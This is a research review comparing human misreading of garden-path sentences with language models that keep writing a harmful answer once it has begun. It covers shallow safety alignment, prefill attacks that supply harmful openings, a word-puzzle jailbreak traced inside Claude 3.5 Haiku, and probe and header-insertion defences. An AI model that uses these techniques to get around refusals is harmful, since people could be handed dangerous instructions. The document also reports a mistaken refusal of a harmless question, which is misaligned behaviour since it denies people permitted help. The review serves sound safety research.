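Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, broke down the activations of two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, into features, patterns that ideally respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "the" or the object of a verb. After a fragment like "After the politician signed the bill", Pythia had active features for two readings of "the bill", as the object of "signed" and as the subject of a new clause.

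These features also influenced what the model wrote next. When the researchers switched off the object features, strengthened the subject features and adjusted those that mark the end of a clause, the model's preferred continuation changed to fit the subject reading. Altering the same number of random features had no effect. At least in these models, processing looks more like Levy's parallel readings than the single reading that Frazier and Rayner proposed for people.

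Keeping the correct reading available should make recovery easier, so Hanna and Mueller looked for two kinds of recovery once the sentence was complete. In what they call repair, a model answers questions about the sentence by selecting some of the grammatical features it computed earlier and ignoring others. In reanalysis, it computes new grammatical features after the disambiguating word.

Pythia's answers were too inaccurate to be informative, and Gemma did neither. Gemma got 71% of the questions right for sentences like the one about the deer and 83% for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song was too long", where guessing would give 50%. But its answers depended on almost none of the features that had guided its reading, and changing those features barely affected its accuracy. Many of the features that did influence its answers favoured "yes" or "no", including some "yes" features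 that respond to phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". The method captures only part of a model's computation, so it cannot rule out reanalysis elsewhere. The results do show that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has repaired its reading.

### What models answer afterwards

Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, tracked the misreading as each sentence progressed. They divided 24 sentences from Christianson and colleagues into five pieces each, asked "Did the man hunt the deer?" after every piece, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa. Surprisal rose in all four models at the disambiguating word, but they continued to favour "yes". With a comma after "hunted", three of the models gave significantly more correct answers at the end, and LLaMA-2 switched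 from "yes" to "no" partway through.

Li and colleagues also estimated the grammatical structure from the activations of two models, which gives some of the evidence missing from the human studies. By the end of the sentence, GPT-2 had moved "the deer" to its correct place in 4 of the 24 sentences and RoBERTa in 11. With the comma, which removes the ambiguity, the numbers rose to 12 and 15. Both should have been close to 24, so the method probably misses some correct structures. Even so, GPT-2's low score without the comma fits incomplete repair better than complete repair with a memory of the first reading.

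In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, people and models answered the same questions. People were right 95.4% of the time on questions like "Did the deer run into the woods?" and 37.0% of the time on questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" The second figure averages the garden-path sentences and their controls. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. People had seen each word for less than half a second, whereas the models had access to the whole sentence as they answered.

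The misreading also appeared in tasks without a leading question. When the researchers asked models to split each sentence into two shorter ones, all the models they scored did worse on the garden-path versions. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew the boy washing the dog when given the sentence "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly".

The same team tested newer models in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), putting questions about difficult sentences to 31 models. The newest was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. With its reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5 answered 46.8% of the questions about garden-path sentences correctly and 93.7% of those about other difficult sentences, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". People scored 25.8%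 on the garden-path sentences and 32.4% on the others. The team conjectures that the other sentences mainly strain memory, which models have plenty of, while garden-path sentences require them to discard a wrong interpretation.

Many recent models can write out reasoning before they answer, which gives them more tokens to correct a misreading. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by people, by GPT-5 with low and high reasoning effort, and by Qwen-8B, a much smaller open model, with reasoning off and on.

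| Garden-path sentence | People | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, high | Qwen-8B, off | Qwen-8B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13 | 32 | 87 | 28 | 1 |
| The complex houses married soldiers | 19 | 45 | 81 | 42 | 23 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | 30 | 45 | 92 | 33 | 50 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | 42 | 65 | 94 | 38 | 61 |

More reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's answers, but it helped Qwen-8B on only two of the four types. The smallest Qwen model got worse on all four, by 28 to 51 percentage points. In the earlier study, asking models to reason step by step made no significant difference, so the benefit seems to depend on how well a model can use the extra text.

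GPT-5's results on the deer-type sentences need a different explanation from its results on the other types. At both settings, it did no better on controls such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" than on the garden-path sentences. It may have been guessing, as many people do, that the man was hunting the deer. If so, its improvement may reflect a stricter approach to the question. On the other three types, GPT-5 did better on the controls, as a true garden-path effect requires.

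### Do larger models recover better?

Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, found the opposite in five older model families. They used 30 openings such as "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill". At first, "that he had arranged to pay" looks like what the householder said. The second "that" shows that these words identify which builder he told, and that his message begins with "the bill", as in "the bill was fair".

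Each model wrote 50 continuations of every opening, and the larger models wrote fewer that were grammatical. A typical ungrammatical continuation was "that the bill in two weeks", which makes sense only if the householder had arranged to pay the bill and the second "that" is a mistake.

To test whether larger models were treating the word as a mistake, Cao and Schuler used openings that contained an actual mistake, such as "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill". Larger models more often continued as if "that" were a typing error. Smaller models more often ignored the beginning and started a new clause with "the bill". The smaller models' better results on the original openings may therefore come from paying less attention to the earlier words rather than from revising a misreading. A strong expectation from the context may have led the larger models to treat the correction as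 noise.

Another test, in which models chose between "himself" and "herself", showed only a weak trend in the same direction. Two versions of Llama-2, the newest family in the study, did about as well on this test as the smaller GPT-2 models. Cao and Schuler note that the trend may reverse in models larger than the ones tested.

### The old reading in later text

A misreading can also affect what a model writes next. Ding had models read a garden-path sentence followed by an unrelated fragment, such as "While the nurse washed", and measured how strongly they preferred to make the next noun the object of "washed". After controls for the missing comma and the choice of verb, the garden-path sentence roughly doubled the odds of this continuation on average across 22 open models. This effect was about three quarters as large as the effect of a sentence in which the man really did hunt the deer.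 People show a similar tendency. In a 2006 study by Roger van Gompel and colleagues, participants gave the verb an object in 33.6% of completions after a garden-path sentence, compared with 29.1% after a version with a comma.

To trace the effect to particular words, Ding then took nine models and replaced the states of "the deer" with states computed from a version with a comma, where the deer is a subject from the start. This removed nearly all of the effect in the two largest models and a little under two thirds of it overall. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" made almost no difference. The models were using states they had computed before the contradiction, even though the context also contained corrected ones.

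The corrected states affected a different measure. In most models, the more surprising the first garden-path sentence was, the less surprising the second one was. So the correction showed up mainly in how the models processed the next sentence, while the abandoned reading showed up mainly in what they were likely to write.

Statements also continued to influence most models after being explicitly corrected. Ding used texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". In a control version, the first sentence said that a dinner was on Thursday. The retracted statement raised the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" relative to this control in eight of nine models, by a factor of roughly 2 to 10. The correction therefore failed to cancel the earlier statement completely, although this does not mean that the models usually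 answered "Thursday". Ding concludes that adding a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the text it corrects.

### Misreading a sentence and misspeaking

The main objection to applying these findings to harmful answers is that misreading is a failure of comprehension, while a harmful answer is something the model produces. This difference matters less for the architecture than for behaviour. A left-to-right model processes its own tokens the same way as a user's, so the states of a harmful opening stay in the context just as those of "the deer" do. But Ding's results suggest that comprehension and production can diverge within a single model, so it might interpret a situation correctly and still be inclined to continue as it began.

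Speech is a closer parallel, because speakers often interrupt themselves to correct their words ("turn left, er, right at the lights"). In 1983, the psycholinguist Willem Levelt analysed 959 such repairs by Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots. He proposed that people monitor their own speech with the system they use to understand others, and that they stop as soon as they detect a problem. If a speaker stopped several words after an error, he inferred that the speaker had noticed it late. He also found that speakers caught more of their errors near the end of a phrase.

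Later evidence suggests that speakers often delay the interruption. In a 2008 study of 448 repairs, Mandana Seyfeddinipur, Sotaro Kita and Peter Indefrey compared major repairs, such as starting a sentence again, with minor ones, such as fixing a single sound. They measured how long speakers paused before each repair, because a speaker who stops immediately still has to plan what to say next. They concluded that people tend to stop when they have a repair ready, which keeps their speech fluent but means they say more of the error.

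A model that continues after an internal sign of harm may therefore still have detected the harm. But the reason people delay a correction may not apply to models. People can plan the correction while they finish a phrase, and the extra words usually do little damage. A model can use a stock refusal, which should need little planning, and every further token of a dangerous answer may give the user something useful.

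A harmful answer also differs from a slip of the tongue in that it may be just what the model's earlier tokens were leading to, whereas a slip departs from what the speaker meant to say. Levelt's data also included repairs by speakers who had said what they intended but judged it unclear or unsuitable. A model that stops because its answer could hurt someone resembles these speakers more than those who picked the wrong word.

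Garden-path sentences are the better comparison when a request looks innocent and a later message or document reveals a harmful purpose, because the new evidence contradicts the model's first interpretation of its task. When the request was openly harmful and the model began to comply anyway, self-repair in speech fits better, because the model has to find the fault in its own output without new information. A prefilled answer resembles both, since the model reads the opening but writes the rest.

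### Five predictions about harmful answers

The comparisons with reading and speech suggest five predictions. They are new here, and none of the experiments above tested them on harmful answers.

1. Detection need not bring revision. The models that Li and colleagues tested showed higher surprisal at the disambiguating word and still answered "yes". A model should likewise sometimes show an internal sign of harm and continue the harmful answer. The prediction fails if a change of course almost always follows such a sign.

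2. Longer commitment makes revision harder. The evidence on reading is mixed. Maina-Kilaas and Levy report that models tend to find the disambiguating word easier after a longer ambiguous phrase, but Ding found that longer phrases led to more wrong answers afterwards. A longer harmful opening also contains more evidence of harm, so a model might detect the problem more readily and still turn back less often. Experiments should therefore measure detection and revision separately.

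3. A boundary or a clear cue helps. A model should turn back more often at the end of a sentence or step, or after an explicit warning, than in the middle of a phrase. The comma in garden-path sentences offers only partial support, because it comes before the misreading and can prevent it altogether. Cao and Schuler's results suggest that a weak cue may fail if the model treats it as an error in the text.

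4. The abandoned course leaves traces. After a model breaks off a harmful answer, its later text should lean further towards the harmful content than if it had refused at once. This effect should be smaller if the system deletes the opening from the model's context than if the model merely retracts it.

5. A pause or second look helps. New tokens can draw on everything the model has written, so having it review a partial answer before continuing should make it more likely to turn back. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5 with garden-path sentences but hurt some smaller models, and the people whom Ferreira and Henderson allowed to read at their own pace gained almost nothing. A good test would compare a review with the same number of filler tokens, to separate the benefit of looking again from that of extra computation.

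## Why do the first few words of an answer decide so much?

If the comparison with misreading holds, it should be harder for a model to turn back the longer its harmful opening is. Tests on harmful answers support this, and most of the added difficulty comes within the first few dozen tokens. Qi and colleagues call the problem shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer and leaves later behaviour largely unchanged. Such a model is reliable if it starts by refusing, but once it has started to comply, it behaves much like a model that never had safety training.

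### What a refusal phrase does on its own

Qi and colleagues compared aligned models, which have had safety training, with base models, which have had only pretraining. They tested Llama-2 on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and the aligned version gave none. The aligned version usually opened with a stock refusal, and an aligned version of Google's Gemma began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

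To see how much of the difference in safety comes from this habit, the researchers started the base models' answers with a refusal phrase and let the models write the rest. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2, base | Gemma, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

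With the longest of these phrases, the base models were about as safe as the aligned ones, although nobody had trained them to refuse. They had learned from ordinary text how refusals usually continue. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to provide what they have declined to give. "I apologize" alone is a weaker cue, perhaps because an apology can introduce many things besides a refusal.

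This gives safety training a shortcut. To look safe in ordinary tests, a model only has to learn to produce the opening, because it already learned the rest in pretraining. The experiment shows that aligned models could have passed the same test by learning only the opening, but it doesn't prove that they learned nothing else.

Qi and colleagues then ran the reverse test, giving aligned models harmful openings. As they supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Many continuations were still not harmful, so a harmful opening makes a harmful answer much more likely, but not certain.

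### Measuring the difference token by token

To find where in an answer safety training has its effect, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of an aligned model and its base version at each position. Both models read the same harmful request x and the same harmful answer y up to that point. At position k, the per-token KL divergence is:

Dₖ = Σ P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × ln [P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

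The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as the aligned model gives more probability to tokens that the base model gave little.

An invented vocabulary of two tokens shows how this works. At the first position, one token begins a refusal and the other begins to comply. The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90:

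0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.90) ≈ 2.139 − 0.145 ≈ 1.99 nats

Further into the harmful answer, both tokens continue it in slightly different words. The aligned model now gives them 0.60 and 0.40, and the base model 0.55 and 0.45:

0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.55) + 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.45) ≈ 0.0522 − 0.0471 ≈ 0.005 nats

The two models are nearly 400 times as far apart at the first token as at the later one. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the researchers found much higher divergence over the first few tokens than afterwards.

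*SafeCOMM* (2025) found the same pattern in three other models, which had been further trained on telecommunications material. On harmful prompts, their predictions differed from those of the unaligned base models over the first few tokens, then quickly converged. The researchers point out that such a model may begin with a refusal and still go on to answer.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, with those of an identical copy that had safety instructions in its prompt. They used 500 harmful examples and compared the predictions on text from the model's own answers. The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after the 30th.

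The two copies differed only in their prompts, so differences in training cannot explain this curve. Even an instruction to be safe had most of its effect at the start of the answer. This suggests that this concentration at the start comes partly from how models continue text and would appear, to some degree, under many methods of safety training.

A low divergence can also hide a useful ability to recover. Suppose a base model has a 0.0001 probability of switching to a refusal at each token of a harmful answer, and an aligned model has a 0.01 probability. If all other tokens are grouped into one outcome, the divergence at each token is only about 0.04 nats. But if these probabilities stay constant for 100 tokens, the aligned model has a 63% chance of switching to a refusal at some point, while the base model has a 1% chance. Interpreting the KL curves therefore also requires tests of what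 the models write.

### Newer models

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested several model families newer than Llama-2, which dates from 2023, using harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. On one set of requests, models that refused almost everything when they wrote the whole answer themselves refused less than 10% of the time after a harmful opening of 25 tokens. These included gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was slower to stop refusing, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens.

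The researchers looked for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" only in the next 50 tokens, so they counted a model as having failed if it turned back later or broke off in other words. Qi and colleagues instead had a judge decide whether the continuation was harmful. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because a model can fail to refuse and still write nothing useful to the person asking.

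*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that the weakness persists across recent downloadable models. However, gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next Thinking resist some kinds of harmful opening better than earlier models did. Outside researchers can't easily run the same test on the newest Claude models because Anthropic has restricted prefilling.

Training that works through a model's reasoning may affect more than the first few words of a response. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes such a method and reports that, on safety data, the trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the final answer. Divergence stayed very low on general data, so the method had not simply changed everything the model wrote. Evidently, a model that writes one token at a time need not have shallow alignment.

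However, a high divergence late in the text does not prove that a model can recover, because the interpretation depends on which text was used for the measurement. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers, where a high value means that the aligned model predicts something different from the base model at a point where the base model would tend to continue the harm. If the text is careful reasoning that ends in a refusal, a high value may mean only that the model has learned a new style of reasoning. Only a test that starts from a harmful opening can distinguish these cases.

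### What training never penalises

Neither example answers nor preference training gives a model much practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Suppose, for illustration, that preference training samples 100,000 answers to harmful requests, and the model opens with a refusal in 99.9% of them. Only the other 100 answers show what it does after a harmful opening. If a safe answer scores 1 and a harmful answer 0, a model that always recovers averages 1.000, and an otherwise identical model that never recovers averages 0.999. Preference training therefore favors the first model only very slightly, even though the two would behave very differently whenever something caused them to begin a harmful answer.

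This explains why models don't learn to recover, but not why training on a complete refusal mainly changes the first few tokens, when the refusal may run to several hundred. The training loss in supervised fine-tuning weights every token equally, so something else must make the later tokens matter less.

### Why predictable tokens teach little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the concentration to a property they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to preserve and extend the course its answer is already on. In their formal version, a base model becomes nearly certain of each next token once an answer is long enough. For every answer y in the training data and every small number ε, there is a position t_c such that:

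P_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₜ) > 1 − ε for every t > t_c

They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful answers. The argument then depends on how much a model learns from a token it already expected.

If zᵢ is the model's score for token i, the probability of that token is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss at each position is −ln p_target, where the target is the next token of the example answer. The gradient shows how fast the loss changes as each score changes, and training adjusts the model in the direction that lowers the loss. Differentiating the loss with respect to the scores gives:

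- for the target token: p_target − 1
- for every other token i: pᵢ

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the target has a probability of 0.5, the two components of the gradient are −0.5 and 0.5. If it has a probability of 0.99, they are −0.01 and 0.01, which is fifty times smaller. A model that already gives "fulfill" a probability close to 1 therefore learns very little from seeing it.

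To get from the scores to the model's parameters, the numbers that training actually adjusts, the researchers use the chain rule. They assume that the scores change with the parameters at a rate no greater than some constant C. They also need a limit on how fast the probabilities change with the scores. Let A be the table of derivatives of every probability with respect to every score, and let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squares of its entries. Then, at every position after t_c:

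‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − p_target² < 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

The predictions at these positions therefore change with the parameters at a rate below C√(2ε), which is close to zero when ε is small.

As a result, most of the signal in each training update comes from the opening tokens of a refusal, and the later tokens contribute little. The updates also barely affect predictions deep inside a harmful answer, even if they change the opening, because near-certain predictions are hard to change. When there are only two possible tokens, lowering the score of one by 1 point reduces its probability from 0.5 to about 0.27. If its probability starts at 0.99, the same change reduces it only to about 0.97.

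The argument also applies to direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training that raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair and lowers that of the rejected one. If the model assigns 99% probability to a token late in the rejected answer, the training signal to lower that probability is also weak, for the same reason.

Lyu and colleagues then extend the result from one training update to many. Each update may make the late predictions slightly less certain, which lets the next update move them a little more. The theorem limits how fast this can build up and shows that the trained model stays close to the base model at late positions. This result covers only training that moves the model a limited distance in total, because the permitted size of each update shrinks as the number of updates grows. The theorem also assumes that training makes the opening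 safe.

The same arithmetic suggests that late positions are not inherently hard to train. Suppose an example answer starts harmfully and then refuses, and the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.01. The gradient component for that token is −0.99, close to the maximum magnitude of 1. The model learns little from late positions in ordinary examples because it already predicts most of those tokens well. Recovery training works by adding tokens there that the model doesn't expect.

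### Does the assumption hold?

The theorem depends on next-token probabilities being close to 1, so Lyu and colleagues measured them in base models. They paired each of 256 harmful requests with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the base versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 gave to each next token. For both kinds of answer, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, far below what the theorem requires.

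The researchers call this a "soft" version of their assumption, not a literal confirmation. They argue that 0.5 is high for an exact word in ordinary prose, where many wordings would work.

That is a reasonable description of how models write, but it doesn't fix the problem with the theorem. If the target has a probability of 0.5, then ε must be at least 0.5, so the limit of 2ε on ‖A‖² is at least 1. Every possible set of probabilities satisfies that limit, so we can't use it to conclude anything about late tokens in particular.

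The gradient's component for the target token has size 1 − p_target, so an average probability of 0.5 means an average component of 0.5, which is also not small. The average is the same whether every token has probability 0.5 or half are near 1 and half near 0. Late tokens also greatly outnumber early ones. If a refusal has 5 opening tokens with components of 0.9 and 300 later tokens with components of 0.5, the sizes add up to 4.5 for the opening and 150 for the rest.

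A weaker form of the account could still be right. Late in a refusal, a model may give "request" and "question" similar probabilities as the next word, while the probability that it goes on refusing is close to one. Training on such tokens mostly teaches the model wording. Because that wording varies from one example to the next, many of these updates may cancel out. By contrast, the same few opening phrases recur in nearly every refusal, so their effects accumulate. Safety would then still be concentrated in the opening, but for a reason that the theorem does not establish. Researchers could test this by tracking the probability that a model continues to refuse in any words, instead of the probability of one exact token.

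Qi and colleagues found some direct evidence that learning concentrates at the start of an answer. They studied how further training on harmful answers undoes a model's alignment. The aligned Llama-2 had much higher loss and much larger gradients on the first few tokens of these answers than on later ones, and its predictions changed most at those positions. After six training steps, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. We would expect these results if the aligned model had kept its ability to continue a harmful answer and had learned mainly not to begin one.

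*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on a token's position rather than its predictability. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that affect early positions receive signals from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. But the model's internal state at an early position is used both to predict the next token and as context for later positions. Signals from later terms concern the second use, and it isn't obvious why they should mainly change which word the answer opens with.

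The two explanations lead to different predictions about an answer whose most uncertain token comes late. Training should change the model strongly at that token if predictability is what matters, but not if position is.

### Is depth the right description?

If a model's safety is "shallow", one remedy would be to extend it over more tokens. Lyu and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because models can also be turned towards harm after a long refusal. In their view, the danger arises whenever the most recent text has set a harmful course, whether at the third token or the three-hundredth.

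The choice of words matters as well as their position. Fu and colleagues found that the tokens with the highest divergence included openers such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and formatting such as the word "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold type. Their early position did not fully explain this divergence. These tokens are typical of a model that has begun to comply with the request. They usually come early because answers that comply usually start to do so in their first words. A token's depth may therefore be a rough proxy for whether the answer has begun to comply.

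That point can also be moved. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B begin each turn by assessing what the user wanted, then write a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and compared them with untrained copies that used the same format. The divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision, and faded during the reply, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens.

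This result fits an explanation based on uncertainty better than one based on position, since the peak came where the model's choice was still open. The test is imperfect because the training rewarded either the decision itself or the safety of the reply that followed from it, and because Lyu and colleagues do not analyse reinforcement learning. Still, the result shows that safety training can concentrate its effect somewhere other than the opening words.

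Ma and colleagues also tested whether the decision controls the reply. In 104 conversations that the models had not seen in training, they replaced the model's decision with their own. When the decision was "refuse", even the untrained models always replied safely, much as the base models of Qi and colleagues did after a refusal phrase. When it was "comply", the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained ones remained much safer than them. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decisions. But when the researchers supplied harmful text after the decision, the trained models became less safe as the text grew longer, gradually for Llama and faster for Qwen.

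In a further experiment, the model wrote its own commitment, whereas usually someone else writes it. The researchers had the untrained Llama model answer direct harmful requests many times, varying the randomness in its choice of tokens. It nearly always chose "refuse". In the few cases where it chose "comply" by chance, about two thirds of the replies were harmful, compared with almost none after "refuse". Some of this difference may come from the requests, because a model is more likely to choose "comply" on a request it was already inclined to answer. But the experiment shows that a model's own words can steer the rest of its reply in much the same way as an experimenter's.

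Whether a model refuses seems to depend on more than the first token. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) altered the activations of a model with 1.5 billion parameters while it continued from a compliant opening. Altering the first half of the answer restored refusals in 42% of cases, compared with only 9% for a single position at the start and 6% for the second half. The answers were only about 20 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens hundreds of tokens later.

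Kwon also found that blocking the model's access to the opening words sharply reduced harmful content, even in models with no safety training. This indicates that models continue a harmful answer mainly through ordinary conditioning on context, as they would continue a recipe, and not through active suppression of safety.

There is one more reason to doubt that depth matters most. In a chat system, a hidden marker shows where the user's message ends and the model's turn begins. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted this marker again partway through harmful answers, in effect starting a new turn. Many models then refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even after a harmful opening of 500 tokens. The harmful text was still in its context, and its parameters had not changed.

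The researchers' explanation is that safety training repeatedly pairs this marker with the choice between refusing and complying, so the tendency to refuse becomes attached to it. If so, the tendency remains as an answer gets longer, but little in the middle of an answer triggers it. This fits the prediction that a clear boundary should help a model turn back, though here the boundary came from outside. The method also worked less well on models with weaker alignment, as one would expect if the marker only brings back a tendency that training has already created.

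## Does a model notice the harm after it has begun to comply?

A model that continues a harmful answer may have no internal sign of the harm, or it may have one that doesn't change what it writes. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers look for the sign in the model's activations. They usually find one, sometimes before the model starts writing. But the sign leads to a refusal much more reliably at the start of an answer than in the middle.

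### An answer that changed course after one sentence

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, when it began a harmful answer and then refused to continue. The user asked how to make a weapon but disguised its name as a word puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, wrote the name, gave one sentence of instructions, and then continued, "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions". When a user asked the same question directly, the model refused at once.

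To follow the computation, the researchers built a second network that imitates part of the model using 30 million interpretable features. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which map the features active while the model produces a particular word and estimate how much each feature contributes to the others and to that word. Because the graphs describe the imitation, they provide only hypotheses about how the real model works. The researchers tested these hypotheses by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

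In the graph for the direct request, features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. These activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which made the model more likely to begin with "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

With the disguised request, this chain did not form. The model pieced the name together using separate groups of features that each favoured some of the letters, and the graph showed nothing that combined them into the concept of the weapon. The model misspelled the name about one time in ten. It had therefore written the name before it represented what the name meant.

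The name was then in the model's context, but the model still did not refuse. At that point, the researchers found, two features that might have signalled a harmful request were active at only about 30% and 10% of their level for the direct request. The researchers hypothesize that the model had registered the topic and a request for instructions but had not connected the two. It connected them only when its own answer restated the request. The features for making the weapon then rose to about 80% of their level for the direct request.

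An intervention supports this account. The researchers activated one of the "making" features early, on the name itself, at ten times its later strength. This activated features for harmful requests, and the model could refuse immediately. Strengthening features for the weapon in general raised the probability of a refusal to as much as 6%, but never made it the most likely outcome.

The model was partway through a sentence by the time it had connected the request with its topic. Just after restating the request, it had about a 5% chance of writing "I" and going on to refuse. One word later, about 30% of its possible continuations still avoided giving specifics. Once it had named the first ingredient, it almost always continued the list until the clause or sentence ended.

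Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, attributes this to features that promote correct grammar and self-consistency. These features are useful in ordinary writing, but here they helped push the model to finish a dangerous sentence. This is a small-scale example of the autoregressive consistency that Lyu and colleagues describe. Anthropic adds that the model recognised the danger "well before" it changed course, although the gap in the answer was only about ten words.

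At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests combined with features that respond to sentence boundaries, making the model more likely to write "However". *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) found a similar tendency in several open models, which were more likely to refuse after a complete sentence. Both results fit the prediction that models can change course more easily at a sentence boundary.

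### What one case can show

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the role of the sentence boundary by switching off the features that respond to new sentences. When they held the model's attention patterns fixed, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly, beginning with "I". When they let the attention patterns change too, the model kept complying. The sentence boundary therefore seems to matter for refusal, but mainly through attention, which these graphs do not explain.

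The researchers suggest that the model may have been "ready to refuse" and waiting for a new sentence. A simpler explanation would be that the harm features multiply the odds of a refusal by the same factor wherever they are active, which has little visible effect where a refusal is very unlikely to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is 100. At the start of a sentence, where the odds might otherwise be 1 to 50, they become 2 to 1. In the middle of a list, where the odds might be 1 to a million, they become only 1 to 10,000, so the model would almost certainly continue the list.

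The case shows that a model can begin a harmful answer before it represents the harm, and can then represent the harm without stopping at once. It doesn't show how often either happens. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose to present cases where it worked. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's computation. Wording also mattered. With slight variations in the request, the model was very likely to refuse at a point where it had only a 5% chance of refusing in the main example.

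The earlier result may not generalise. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary notes, describes a request to the same model that disguised the same topic in another way. The model refused, but the features for making the weapon, which had seemed important before, played no visible part. Much of the influence came from parts of the computation that the method cannot interpret.

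The model even refused a harmless version, in which the user asked how to detect such a weapon. Its refusal wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating one. According to the graph, the word "creating" came partly from the refusal already in progress, because "I do not provide" had to be followed by something that the model would refuse to provide. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the sentence described the user's question correctly. The need to finish a sentence coherently can therefore prolong a mistaken refusal as well as a harmful answer.

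### A clearer signal at the start of a new turn

Attribution graphs take hours of human work per prompt, so they can't show how common such signals are. Probes take much less work. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, sampling every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of each answer. At each point, they compared activations at the latest token of the answer with activations at an inserted assistant header, the hidden marker that normally opens the model's turn.

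Probes at the header were more than 99.5% accurate on conversations not used to train them, across models from several developers. Probes at the latest token were consistently less accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the header activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the answer and moved apart as it grew longer, while the activations at the latest token became harder to distinguish.

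The difference may arise because a model's state in the middle of a sentence is largely about which word comes next, whereas at the header the model has to determine how to respond. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku offer some support. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that features for harmful requests often became active on the line breaks just before the model's turn, and that the model often stored important information on punctuation.

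The probes may have become more accurate just because a longer answer contains more evidence of harm. But refusals also became rarer as answers got longer, which fits the prediction that harm can become easier to detect, and the answer harder to abandon, the longer a model complies.

The researchers measured the clear signal at a header that would not normally be there. Zhang and colleagues describe the header as unlocking a judgment that the model has already made, but inserting it also makes the model compute something new from the text so far. The information it needs must already be in the context, but the model may not combine that information into a clear judgment during ordinary writing. The weaker results at the latest token are a better guide to what is available without the header.

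Zhang and colleagues turned the finding into two safeguards. In the first, the system periodically copies the unfinished answer, adds a header to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system ends the answer with that refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer. In the second, a probe reads the activations at the inserted header and stops the answer if it detects harm.

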